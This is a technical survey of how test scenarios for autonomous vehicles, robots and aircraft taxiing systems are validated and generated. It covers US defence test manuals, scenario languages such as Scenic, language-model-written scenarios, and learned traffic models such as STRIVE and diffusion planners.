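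Under the first manual, testers must validate a simulation before they accredit it, or formally accept it for one intended use. The validation must cover that use and the relevant part of the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. Validation for an earlier purpose does not automatically carry over.

The plan for this validation has to name the factors that the testers will vary. Earlier guidance on the same subject, *Guidance on Valid of Mod Sim used in OT and LF Assess* (2014), already likened the range of conditions to the factors and levels of a designed experiment. The 2024 manual also requires planners to describe any fixed conditions and missing parameters that may significantly influence the results. The manual's reason is that a simulation "may be considered valid under some conditions and not others".

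In effect, this requires planners to list the important frozen variables. For RAPT's sea trial, they would have had to write down the strength and direction of the tidal current before the vehicle entered the water. But planners can list only the frozen variables they have noticed, and listing a variable does not test it. A programme can meet the requirement by writing "current taken from tide files".

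The rule also fits factors better than structure. "All attackers follow one route" is a condition that the testers do not vary, so a careful planner could list it, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a missing number. The manual does ask programmes that combine several systems to consider events that occur at different times, from outside events to operators' actions. A list of factors and levels can't easily represent such a series, and the planners would have to decide how many events it may contain.

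Adaptive search fits poorly with the planning rules, which require the plan to list the specific test points that the simulation will run and to justify them by mathematical test design. Unlike a Latin hypercube, an adaptive sampler has no complete list until the search is over. For programmes under the oversight of the Pentagon's test director, the final plan is due at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official runs. Testers could search earlier and enter the chosen scenarios in the plan, much as the RAPT team picked its pairs before going to sea.

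The larger difficulty is that a search for failures tends to move into conditions where live trials are dangerous or rare, such as the strongest currents or the closest encounters. The Department of Defense tells programmes to collect live data so that they extrapolate as little as possible, and warns that a lack of live data may rule out accreditation for part of the envelope. An evolving encoding can also leave the validated region by changing the scenario's structure. Live trials against one group of attackers are weak evidence that the simulation represents three groups correctly, because against three groups the defenders have to divide their attention. Each new structure that the search proposes may need its own validation.

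The manual offers some help for such cases, including comparison with a more detailed model, sensitivity analysis and review by experts. It also forbids testers to validate a simulation with the data they used to build or tune it. If the RAPT team had used its results at sea to correct its tide files, it would have needed new runs to show that the correction worked. The manual separates random errors, which shrink as samples accumulate, from systematic errors, such as the one in the tide files, which do not.

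Under the second manual, testers must search more broadly. They must define the operational space, explain the system's performance across all of it, and connect the live system to simulations to explore failure states. Their plans must account for surroundings that may push the system outside its expected limits. One suggested technique is combinatorial testing, which aims to cover all interactions of the input parameters. Covering all interactions of the four boat factors would take 81 combinations instead of nine, but the routes would still be the same in all of them.

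It also tells testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, to base it on existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning, and to let it grow over time. Planning scenarios make results comparable, but their structure was chosen for another purpose. The requirement to include examples unlike the training data favours departing from that structure, and a search that can add a group or a decoy is one way to produce such examples.

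The Department of Defense currently limits the AI manual to more mature kinds of AI, especially supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore would not cover a patrol boat that learned to intercept attackers by trial and error in simulation, although testers would particularly want to examine how such a boat behaves against an unfamiliar number of attackers.

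## Scenarios written as programs by engineers and language models

An algorithm that evolves enemy tactics changes a scenario's structure during the search. Engineers can also write the structure beforehand as a scenario program, code that uses random choices and conditions to describe a family of scenarios. A tool then samples individual scenarios from the program. More recently, researchers have had language models write these programs and similar descriptions, hoping to get situations the engineers did not think of.

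### A car between a truck and a van

Daniel Fremont, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues introduced Scenic, a language for scenario programs, in 2019. The following program describes a car squeezed between two other vehicles on a straight motorway. It leaves out the lines that load the map and the simulator.

```
param weather = Uniform('clear', 'rain')
front = Range(10, 50)
back = Range(10, 50)
ego = new Car
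truck = new Truck ahead of ego by front
van = new Car behind ego by back, with speed Range(20, 30)
require front + back < 40
```

In Scenic, `ego` is the vehicle under test. `Range` draws a number between two limits, and `Uniform` picks one item from a list. The last line is a validity constraint that makes Scenic discard every draw in which the two gaps add up to 40 m or more. By default, Scenic also discards scenes in which objects overlap.

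The program places the truck and the van relative to the car, so Scenic never samples a scene in which the truck starts behind the car.

VerifAI, a testing toolkit from the same research group, connects Scenic programs to a search. An engineer marks the random choices that the sampler should control, for example by writing `VerifaiRange` instead of `Range`. If all four choices above are marked, the parameter vector is (weather, front, back, speed), and the sampler uses the scores of earlier runs to pick the next vector. Scenic keeps drawing any unmarked choice at random. If the engineer leaves the weather unmarked and the car's software fails only in rain, the same vector leads to a failure in about half of its runs, and the sampler cannot link those failures to rain.

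The search still cannot go beyond what the program describes, so no vector adds a fourth vehicle, puts the van in the next lane or makes the truck brake. In Scenic, an ordinary if-statement that builds the scene also cannot depend on a random value, so this program always creates one car, one truck and one van.

Engineers can write behaviours that react during the run and have Scenic choose at random between several sub-scenarios. The search can then reach only the scenarios that the branches they wrote can produce. If engineers write six branches and Scenic picks among them evenly, each branch gets about a sixth of the simulations.

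### What rejected scenes cost

In the motorway program, only one draw in eight satisfies the last line, so Scenic needs eight draws on average for each usable scene. This adds little time when a draw takes a thousandth of a second and a simulation takes a minute. With five independent conditions that each accept one draw in eight, however, only one draw in 32,768 satisfies them all, and finding a scene takes about 33 seconds.

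Some rules can be checked only after a run finishes, such as a rule that the van must come within 5 m of the car at some point. A scenario that breaks such a rule wastes a simulation run rather than just a draw. If one run in eight satisfies the rule, 10,000 runs yield 1,250 usable results.

Engineers can often avoid rejection by rewriting the program. Here they could draw `front` between 10 and 30 and then draw `back` between 10 and `40 - front`. Every draw is then valid, but some scenes become more common. The value of `front` lies between 28 and 30 m in 10% of the rewritten program's scenes, compared with 1% of the original's accepted scenes. The change is harmless if the testers only want to find failures, but it distorts any estimate of how often failures occur.

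An adaptive sampler also needs a score for every vector it proposes, and Scenic lets testers set the score for rejected scenes. If that score indicates a failure, the sampler will concentrate its proposals near the line where the two gaps add up to 40 m, as it would near the recovery point in the one-obstacle example.

### Fixed events or conditions on a manoeuvre

ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, maintains two scenario formats under the name OpenSCENARIO. An OpenSCENARIO XML file lists the vehicles, their starting positions and events, each with a trigger. In a cut-in, one event might make the other car change lane over three seconds once the gap falls below 20 m. Engineers can replace the numbers with parameters and vary them, but every variant contains the same events.

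In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the newer format, engineers state what has to be true of a manoeuvre, for example that the other car starts in a neighbouring lane and ends in the tested car's lane, 5 to 30 m ahead. They can also write conditions that link parameters. A tool then looks for concrete runs that satisfy the description. Anything the description leaves open may vary, so it can cover a cut-in from the left or the right, or one with a pause halfway.

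In principle, this covers far more runs than an XML file does. In practice, the coverage depends on the tool, because the standard does not specify which of the permitted runs a tool should produce. A tool that always moves the other car smoothly from the left satisfies the description but never produces the hesitating driver, which the fixed cut-in ranges also leave out.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

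Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. A neural network uses images from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with Scenic and VerifAI in the flight simulator X-Plane.

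Their Scenic program varies the surroundings as well as the starting position:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Clouds | Six types |
| Rain | None in two runs out of three, otherwise 25% to 100% |
| Starting position across the runway | Up to 8 m either side of the centreline |
| Starting position along the runway | Anywhere in a stretch of 2,000 m |
| Starting direction | Up to 30 degrees either side of straight ahead |

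The program allows rain only with the three heaviest cloud types. If it drew clouds and rain independently, one run in six would have rain from a clear or lightly clouded sky. Linking the two choices prevents such runs, so the program does not have to reject any.

The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed much further, and some in which it left the runway. The road and drone competitions fixed the weather and light, so their searches could not have found most of these failures.

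The vector's entries have plain meanings, which helped the team find the causes of failures. They compared the failing runs, saw that conditions such as the time of day made a difference, and then ran tests that varied one suspected condition and held the others fixed. They used what they learned to retrain the network. The retrained network no longer had several of the failures and followed the centreline better overall.

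The retrained network may still fail in conditions that the program cannot express. Each scene has only one aircraft on a runway, so no other aircraft casts a shadow or blocks the view of the centreline, and the camera is never dirty. Training on more scenes from the same program would not show the network these conditions.

### What the language model writes

Engineers need to know both the language and the road to write a good Scenic program, but a language model can write one from a single sentence. Recent work applies this ability in several ways, each using ordinary software to turn the model's text into a runnable scenario.

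*SPHINX* begins with a driving policy that has already failed. It records which parts of the camera image influenced the policy, how uncertain the steering was and how abruptly the commands changed. A model that can read images turns this record into a diagnosis, such as braking too late for an oncoming car. Another model plans a new scenario meant to provoke the same weakness, specifying the road layout, other vehicles, timing and weather. A fixed compiler translates the plan into a script for Scenic or the driving simulators CARLA and BeamNG.

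*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* starts from crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety agency, NHTSA. One model rewrites a crash report as a short story, a second turns the story into a scenario file, and a third adjusts the file's numbers to bring the cars closer together.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses two small models that run on a laptop. One lists obstacle positions in a circular room, which a simulated robot has to cross to reach numbered tiles in the right order. The other criticises the layout before the simulation runs. If the robot does badly, the program requests similar layouts, and otherwise it requests something different from the recent ones.

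In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes conditions instead of positions, using signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measured quantities over time. For example, the team's own specification for a braking car ahead requires it to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting 0.8 to 2 seconds into the run, so that a car behind would hit it without reacting. A solver then changes the other car's movement in an existing traffic scene as little as possible until the conditions hold.

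The solver also looks for a response that would let a stand-in for the tested car avoid the collision. The stand-in cannot respond until 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes visible. If no such response exists, the scenario is discarded. This excludes unfair attacks, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

### Who chooses the templates

The range of subjects the models can write about is limited, in the crash-record study mostly by the simulator. The NHTSA data contained 2,295 crashes. The researchers dropped the 384 whose descriptions were blacked out, then kept only crashes in which each vehicle drove straight ahead, turned left or turned right, because the simulator could easily reproduce only those movements. This left 235 crashes and excluded, for example, those involving reversing cars.

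The paper sorts the remaining crashes into templates by road type, the movement of each vehicle and the presence of roadworks. It counts 25 permissible templates, although its categories give 54 combinations. Only 14 templates occurred in the data, and one of them, two vehicles going straight at a junction without roadworks, accounted for 104 of the 235 crashes. The instructions to the language model then ruled out rear-end and head-on collisions, so real failures of either kind could not become tests.

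Zeng and colleagues took their descriptions from NHTSA's list of 37 situations that precede crashes, and they report how many the method could handle:

| Pre-crash types | Number | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Involve another road user | 23 | 71.3% |
| Can be expressed with the public data used | 16 | 57.8% |
| Gave at least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% |

For two of the seven types that dropped out in the second row, the data lacked traffic-light states. For the other five, it lacked agents or manoeuvres such as reversing. The model's fixed vocabulary covers gaps, speeds, accelerations, lane positions and distances between vehicles, but not wet roads, low sun or missed detections. Fixed rules for each type determine which vehicle attacks.

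Hodge and colleagues' format allows one to ten stationary obstacles. When the researchers removed the description of the room from the instructions, the model produced obstacles of size 4, above the permitted maximum of 3. It also sometimes placed more than ten obstacles, even though the instructions included that limit. The researchers suggest catching this in the software check, since more instructions can make small models less reliable.

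*SPHINX* leaves the planner more freedom but filters the result. A scenario must run without errors, obey the laws of motion and follow traffic rules, so that a crash is the policy's fault. The paper describes the traffic-rule filter as requiring the other vehicles to keep to their direction of travel. Unless the filter is looser than described, it would reject wrong-way drivers, which are one of the five scene types on which the paper evaluates its method and the subject of its main worked example.

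### Drafts that do not survive the checks

In Zeng and colleagues' study, a type checker rejected 111 of 698 first drafts before simulation, and 61 of those could not have run at all. The checker looks for mistakes such as an unknown quantity, or a condition that lets the tested car react to an attack before the attack is visible. It returns the error to the language model, which gets up to three attempts to correct it.

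The 111 rejected drafts gave 3 valid scenarios when the team ran them without repairing them and 15 after repair. The check takes almost no computing time compared with the solver, which needed about three minutes per run on one processor thread. Of the 698 attempts, 152 were valid, so the repaired drafts supplied about a tenth of the valid scenarios.

A draft can pass the checker and still exclude the scenario it is meant to describe. In 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached the solver, the conditions the solver could not satisfy included one about staying on the road. Typically, the model had required a crossing or turning vehicle to stay within the tested car's road from the start, which a vehicle coming from a side street cannot do. Somebody reading only the count of failures might conclude that the situation is impossible, when a single misplaced condition ruled it out.

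Results also vary between drafts. The team compared pairs of drafts for the same description and traffic scene. At least one draft was valid in 75 pairs, and in 52 of those the other failed. Testers who request only one draft per situation will therefore miss some situations that a second request would have produced.

The formal notation may help less than these totals suggest. The team also had the models write program code that scores a scenario, which a solver then tries to optimise, and this gave 100 valid attempts out of 698, against 152 for the specifications. But the comparison the team planned in advance, on the 12 types that all six models ran, showed a difference of only four percentage points (confidence interval −8 to +14). The two approaches also used different solving procedures, so even the larger difference does not come from the notation alone.

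### How many scenarios ran, and what failed

The number of scenarios differs widely between the studies:

| System tested | Scenarios run | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based driver, crash records | 20 | Hit traffic cones, braked early, swung from side to side |
| Robot in a circular room | 512, each repeated 50 times | Got stuck, hit obstacles, visited the wrong tile |
| Learned motion planners, formal specifications | 100 per data set | Hit the attacking vehicle |
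| Camera-based driving policies, *SPHINX* | Not reported | Late braking and hesitant steering |

Traffic cones provide the best evidence that scenarios written as programs can expose a wider range of failures. The usual template for a car braking ahead varies only the two speeds, so it cannot put cones on the road. In the crash-record study, all four scenarios that ended in a collision before any adjustment contained cones. In one of them, the language model had added the cones by mistake, as the template specified no roadworks. The rule-based driver mainly keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, which explains its weakness with cones, but a search over speeds and gaps would not have found that weakness.

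The study's other new finding, that the driver also suffers side collisions, is less well supported. The paper illustrates it with a roundabout scenario, but its table gives the closest distance in that scenario as 3.6 m before adjustment and 8 m afterwards, and the instructions count a collision only below 2 m. A motorway scenario with a gap of 12 cm fits the claim better.

In the robot study, the models' layouts caused more failures than random ones, partly because they contained more obstacles and tiles. The models usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the maximum of each. One random generator placed one to ten obstacles and the other five to ten, and both used one to twenty tiles. A random generator that always used the maximum of both would have shown how much the arrangement contributed. Hodge and colleagues also report arrangements that random placement would seldom produce,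 such as blocking lines, arcs and dense clusters around the robot's starting point. They write that their method "does not have the coverage or completeness of Random generation", and recommend using both methods.

*SPHINX* instead measures how well driving policies perform after retraining on the generated scenes. Averaged over five scene types, the success rates of four policies rose from 22–37% to 86–93%. Retraining with two earlier tools based on language models gave 42–54% and 58–70%. The gain is large, but the test set pools scenarios generated by all the methods, including *SPHINX*, and the paper does not say whether the training scenes were kept out of it. The scene types are familiar, such as a cut-in, sudden braking and a parked car pulling out. No comparison removes only the diagnosis of the failure, so the results do not show how much it contributes.

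### Planner failures on original and generated scenes

Zeng and colleagues ran three motion planners on 100 valid scenarios from each of two data sets, nuScenes and CommonRoad, and on the original scenes that the solver had edited to make them. A run counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or left the road. The original nuScenes scenes came from a generative model trained on recordings, which is also a kind of encoding with its own limits.

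The two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the generated scenes than on the originals. A rule-based planner that reacts to other traffic failed in 8% of the generated scenes and 1% of the originals. Seven of its eight failures were collisions with the attacking vehicle that simple braking would have avoided.

The differences depend on the type of scenario. On CommonRoad, Flow Planner's failure rate was 17 percentage points higher when the car ahead braked and 9 points higher in cut-ins. For Diffusion Planner, the other learned planner, the increases were 12 and 4 points, and the 4-point increase could be due to chance.

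The default scenarios were mild. In an independent check, the car avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from the main comparison by braking in its lane, and it never needed to brake harder than 2.0 m/s². By comparison, the 12 m cut-in worked through under the UN regulation needs 3.8 m/s². The team then required the attacking vehicle to brake to a standstill, and required that by the time the tested car is allowed to react, it must already need more than 4 m/s² to stop safely behind that vehicle.

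| Scenario type | Planner | Failures, default condition | Failures, harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes, nuScenes (64 cases) | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% |
| | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% |
| Car ahead brakes, CommonRoad (82 cases) | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% |
| | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% |
| Cut-in, nuScenes (62 cases) | Flow Planner | 9% | 58% |
| | Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% |

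Adding one clause, which the researchers wrote themselves, changed the failure rates more than switching from original to generated scenes had. The planner tests all seem to use the four specifications in the team's own library, whose constants the team had set during development, rather than the drafts that the language models wrote for NHTSA's list. The tests show that formal specifications can produce demanding scenes, but they provide little evidence of what a language model adds.

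Almost all of the additional failures are collisions with a vehicle that brakes, cuts in, turns or crosses. Any catalogue of manoeuvres contains these situations, so the failures are not new in kind either. The method's advantage is that engineers can describe another situation without writing new code, as long as the predicates and the traffic data cover it.

### Whether the attacker drives plausibly

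Zeng and colleagues try to keep the attackers plausible by making only small changes to the original scene and by bounding acceleration and turning. They also compared the attackers' accelerations with those of vehicles in the recordings, using the average amount by which the values of one group would have to shift to match the other:

| Difference from recorded accelerations | nuScenes | CommonRoad |
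|---|---|---|
| Recordings, one half against the other | 0.15 m/s² | 0.10 m/s² |
| Same vehicles before the attack was added | 0.47 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² |
| Generated attackers | 0.89 m/s² | 1.08 m/s² |

The attackers therefore drive less like recorded vehicles than the unedited ones do, which is expected because they brake hard on purpose. A method that adds up hand-weighted objectives produced accelerations about as unusual, but it moved its attackers 8 to 9 m from their original paths on average, compared with 5 to 6 m. The measure also cannot distinguish a rare manoeuvre from an implausible one, because it compares accelerations in aggregate. A car that brakes to a standstill on an empty motorway for no reason scores the same as one that brakes for a queue.

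Basing scenarios on crash records doesn't guarantee that they are plausible, even though real drivers caused those crashes. The simulated car in the crash-record study can only drive normally, brake suddenly, or accelerate and then brake. The first model received that list and fitted its stories to it. In at least four of the 20 stories, the other driver speeds up and then brakes abruptly or late, three times at a junction and once in a roundabout. The model made up the crash in one of these stories because the records in its group contained no details of what had happened.

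## Scenarios drawn from models trained on recorded data

A crash report covers an accident in a few sentences, and the language models in the crash-record study had to invent the missing details. Test cars record far more, including the position, heading and speed of nearby vehicles several times a second. Researchers train generative models on these recordings and search for dangerous situations among those the models can produce. Engineers no longer have to list manoeuvres or write a program, but much of what they used to decide now depends on the choice of recordings.

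Many of these models are variational autoencoders, the type of network that supplied the learned coordinates for road tests, but each latent vector now represents one vehicle's movements instead of a road. The parameter vector is x = (z₁, …, z_N), and the decoder takes the place of the encoding g. The decoder usually also receives the map and the vehicles' movements just before the scenario starts, neither of which the search can change.

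### A search for collisions in latent space

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) introduced a method called STRIVE. Its traffic model was trained only on the cars and trucks in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The system under test is a planner, which receives the exact positions of other vehicles and chooses its own car's path.

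Each search starts from an eight-second recording:

1. STRIVE fixes the first two seconds and finds the latent vectors that reproduce the other six.
2. The decoder turns the vectors into accelerations and turns for every vehicle. A simple model of a steered vehicle converts these into paths, so no car can slide sideways.
3. The planner drives through this traffic.
4. STRIVE scores the result, changes all the vectors slightly in the direction that improves the score, and returns to step 2.

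The score to be minimised has four terms:

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv falls as another vehicle comes closer to the tested car. L_prior rises when a vector is unlikely under the traffic model, and L_init rises when the vector moves away from the recorded scene. L_coll rises when the other vehicles hit each other or leave the road.

Finding which direction improves the score requires information about how the tested car would respond to a small change in traffic, but the planner is a black box that doesn't provide it. STRIVE therefore keeps a stand-in for the car inside the traffic model, with its own latent vector, and repeatedly adjusts it to match the path the planner actually drove. For the rule-based planner in the tests, the stand-in ended 1.23 m from the car's true position.

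### Relaxing the penalty for the attacker

The term L_prior should keep the search near the training data. But the recordings contain no collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found that with a large penalty hardly any vehicle could reach the planner's car. They therefore weight the penalty separately for each vehicle:

L_prior = −(1/N) · Σᵢ γᵢ · log p(zᵢ),  γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

p(zᵢ) is the likelihood of vehicle i's vector, given the map and the first two seconds. The share δᵢₜ is exp(−dᵢₜ) divided by the sum of that expression over all vehicles and moments, where dᵢₜ is the vehicle's distance from the tested car at time t. If one vehicle comes much closer to the tested car than the others do, its shares add up to nearly one, so its γ is almost zero.

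The shares depend on differences in distance. Suppose distances are in metres, and one vehicle comes within 20 m of the car while the others stay at least 30 m away. The nearest vehicle's largest exponential is then at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of any other vehicle. In a scene with ten vehicles, less than 1% of its penalty remains, although it is still 20 m away. The same γ multiplies L_init, so the attacker can also leave its recorded path. Only the decoder, the steering model and L_coll still constrain it, while the surrounding traffic has to stay ordinary.

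### A check that the crash was avoidable

A car boxed in by several others may be unable to avoid a collision, so STRIVE runs a second search after each collision it finds. This search keeps the other vehicles on the same paths and changes the stand-in's vector to look for a likely path without a collision. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scenario.

The check is lenient in the same way as Klischat and Althoff's test for collision-free paths, because the search uses the other vehicles' future movements. It can also be too strict, because the search may miss a path that exists.

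Rempe and colleagues started with 1,200 recorded sequences and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to yield a useful collision. After the search altered these scenarios, the rule-based planner collided in 27.4% of them, compared with 1.2% before. The check found a way to avoid the collision in 86.8% of those cases. About 24 of every 100 searches therefore produced a usable failure, and each search took six to seven minutes with ten vehicles.

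The STRIVE paper also compared its method with a search that directly changes the accelerations of one chosen attacker, without a learned traffic model. In this comparison, the tested car replayed its recorded path.

| Measure | Direct search | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
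| Negative log-likelihood under STRIVE's traffic model | 963 | 323 |
| Avoidable collisions | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The fourth row favours STRIVE because it is measured with STRIVE's own model. The first two rows are better evidence, although L_coll directly penalises STRIVE for leaving the road.

The collisions showed that the planner could not change lanes, so it could not swerve away from a car coming head-on or from behind. Rempe and colleagues had built the planner and already knew of this limit, so the result is more a test of the search than a discovery. Retuning the planner on the generated scenarios cut its collision rate in them from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised the rate in ordinary traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. With a second group of settings, which a small network switched on when the traffic looked dangerous, the rates were 54.3% in the generated scenarios and 4.6% in ordinary traffic.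 Some of the improvement may occur because the replayed traffic does not react to the retuned planner.

Later researchers kept the learned model and changed how they search it. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), *DiffScene* first generates safe traffic with a model trained on natural driving and then adds dangerous objectives. *AdvDiffuser* (2024) applies a similar model to an autoencoder's latent vectors and steers it with a separate reward function. *RiskFlow* (2026) generates traffic that responds to the tested car during the run. The conflict that made STRIVE relax its penalty remains. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes it as a recurring tension in which searching only for danger produces unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism makes the attacks less effective.

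### Steering a diffusion model towards danger

A diffusion model learns from recordings to which researchers have added random noise, and its task is to recover the originals. To generate new traffic, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a set of trajectories remains. Testers can steer this process without retraining the model. They write an energy function E(x) that is low for dangerous trajectories, and at each step they push the unfinished trajectories towards lower energy. Ideally, the results then follow the distribution

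p(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(−β·E(x))

where q(x) is the probability under the unsteered model and β sets the strength of the push.

Suppose scenarios are sampled in proportion to q(x)exp(−βE(x)), where q(x) is the model's probability for scenario x and E(x) is the scenario's energy. If the model assigns a hard cut-in a probability 1,000 times lower than staying in lane, and the cut-in's energy is lower by 1, the two become about equally likely at β = 6.9. At β = 10, the cut-in is about 22 times as likely as staying in lane. But if q(x) is zero for some manoeuvre, the product stays zero however large β is.

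In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the tester picks one vehicle on a motorway as the attacker, and a diffusion model trained on nuPlan's 1,500 hours of human driving generates its path. The other vehicles follow a standard car-following rule, and pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements. The model generates a new path at every simulation step, so the attacker responds to the tested planner, which does not happen in STRIVE's finished scenarios.

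One of Pal and colleagues' energy functions uses the time and distance at which two vehicles would pass closest if neither changed speed. Minimising it directly makes the attacker drive at the car's present position, which often causes abrupt collisions that no planner could avoid. They therefore compare the attacker's position at step k with the car's position several steps later, so that the attacker aims for a point ahead of the car and the planner has time to react.

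The exact steering push cannot be calculated while much of the noise remains, and the usual approximation is reliable only near the end of denoising. The method applies it in the low-noise stage and uses 20 steps instead of 10, with more of them at low noise. By then the broad course of the path is probably already set, so steering may sharpen a cut-in more easily than it turns an ordinary drive into one.

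According to Pal and colleagues, the scenarios exposed weaknesses that standard benchmarks had missed. The planners often braked late instead of moving out of the way early, and the researchers' own planner, which did better in ordinary traffic, lost more performance in the dangerous scenes. The dangers are still the familiar cut-ins, sudden braking and combinations of the two that the energy functions describe. The model generates the attacker's detailed movements, which a catalogue of manoeuvres would reduce to a few numbers.

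### What the recordings put within reach

A parameter list for a cut-in describes one vehicle by a few ranges of values. STRIVE changes every vehicle at once, so one car can slow down while a second moves over to make room and a third closes the gap behind, without an engineer having to think of that combination first. In its tests, cars turned around in front of the planner and pulled out into oncoming traffic, although nobody had written a template for either maneuver.

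An encoding learned from recorded data still rules out some scenarios entirely, as any other encoding does. STRIVE cannot add a vehicle, change the first two seconds of a scenario, or put a pedestrian on the road. It also cannot produce scenarios with wet roads or missed detections.

Other limits are a matter of degree, because a behaviour can be rare in the data instead of absent. In a set of 44,600 recorded lane changes, the size of one data set described below, a manoeuvre that drivers perform once in 100,000 lane changes has a 64% chance of not appearing. One that they perform once in 10,000 would appear four or five times on average, which gives a network little to learn from. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the imbalance between normal and dangerous events as a frequent limit on methods that learn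 from data.

A search can avoid dependence on a trained traffic model by choosing the attacker's actions directly. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates two control values per vehicle and time step and passes them through the same kind of steering model that STRIVE uses. Such a search can find a swerve that no driver in the recordings made. Without a traffic model to constrain the search, the objective has to contain everything that separates a plausible swerve from an absurd one, and SAGA's objective includes traffic rules and physical limits. Wang and colleagues report a success rate 2% above that of KING, an earlier method of this type.

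### Crashes assembled from ordinary driving

Adding crashes to the training data seems the simplest remedy. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder only on collisions. Despite the title, the collisions in their experiments are synthetic. For one-way traffic, they took a car that had just changed lane in German motorway recordings and combined it with a vehicle that had been near the same spot at another time. For intersections, they ran a traffic prediction program until road users collided. They collected 7,000 states for each of three collision types: front impact, left sideswipe and right sideswipe.

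Seven numbers describe each state, including the relative position and heading of the two vehicles and their speeds. The autoencoder compresses them to five. Lu and colleagues then used a clustering program to divide the one-way states into three groups by distance. They measured purity, the share of states that belong to the most common type in their group. Purity was 0.99 in the latent space and 0.58 for the seven raw numbers, while random grouping would give about a third.

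The latent space is clearly more convenient for picking a type of collision. It may not contain anything new, because the team had assigned the types by calculating how the two vehicles overlapped, which depends on the same positions and headings. Scale could also explain part of the difference. On a motorway, speeds vary by tens of metres per second and sideways offsets by a few metres, so the raw distance between two states mostly reflects speed, whereas the autoencoder rescales its inputs. Clustering the raw numbers after the same rescaling would show how much the training added.

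To generate a scenario, the program changes the traffic predictor's weights slightly, over 30 steps, until the predicted state lies near the chosen cluster. The program therefore searches over the predictor's weights and uses the latent space only to set the target. The baseline in the next table instead leaves the predictor unchanged and picks the most collision-prone of its predicted futures.

| Requested collision | One-way traffic, baseline | One-way traffic, new method | Intersection, baseline | Intersection, new method |
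|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sideswipe | 1.2% | 14.7% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Right sideswipe | 0.7% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Front impact | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The percentages are the shares of all runs that ended in the requested collision type. In one-way traffic, the method produced front impacts less often than the baseline. It caused a collision of any type in 7.9% of those runs, but only about one in 13 of these collisions was a front impact. The front-impact cluster was nearly pure, so good separation in the latent space did not guarantee that the search could reach it. One possible reason for the low rate is that a car can usually brake for a slower vehicle ahead.

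The synthetic states also describe only the moment of impact. Real crash recordings would show the seconds before it, when a driver looks away or misjudges a gap. The method fills in those seconds with a predictor trained mostly on normal driving.

### Implausible scenes and rare ones

A penalty on unlikely vectors removes false failures, such as a car that makes a U-turn across a motorway for no reason. It also steers the search away from realistic failures, such as a driver who falls asleep and drifts slowly across two lanes. If the recordings contain neither event, the model has no basis for distinguishing them, and both get a low likelihood. Likelihood rewards in step-by-step searches have the same effect, but testers write the probability model for those searches and can correct it. In a trained model, the mistake is spread over many thousands of weights, which makes it harder to correct.

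Physical limits make a better filter in principle, since a tyre has the same grip in a rare manoeuvre as in a common one. But the limits have to be physical. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, an October 2026 study from the Technical University of Munich and Mercedes-Benz, checked generated motorway manoeuvres against three limits:

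- total acceleration of at most 0.8 g, the grip of dry asphalt
- sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s²
- sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, of at most 5 m/s³

Only the first is a limit of the tyres. The second is a limit for comfortable driving, and the third comes from an ISO standard. In the study, 23% of the recorded lane crossings to the right failed the check, although real cars had driven them. Measurement noise may explain some of these failures, because calculating jerk from positions amplifies small errors. Testers who used this check as a validity constraint would still discard all the crossings that failed, probably including the most aggressive.

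The three limits also cannot account for all of these failures. Their separate failure rates for that manoeuvre add up to about 16%, so the published total must include failures on other limits, presumably those on forward acceleration and sideways speed in the same table.

Mammen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing generated manoeuvres with recorded ones instead of requiring every generated manoeuvre to pass. They tested four models trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways, in which a vehicle cuts into the tested car's lane, leaves it or crosses it. The main model is an autoencoder with ten latent coordinates. The others are a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network trained to tell its output from real data, and a transformer and a recurrent network, which both continue a recorded manoeuvre step by step.

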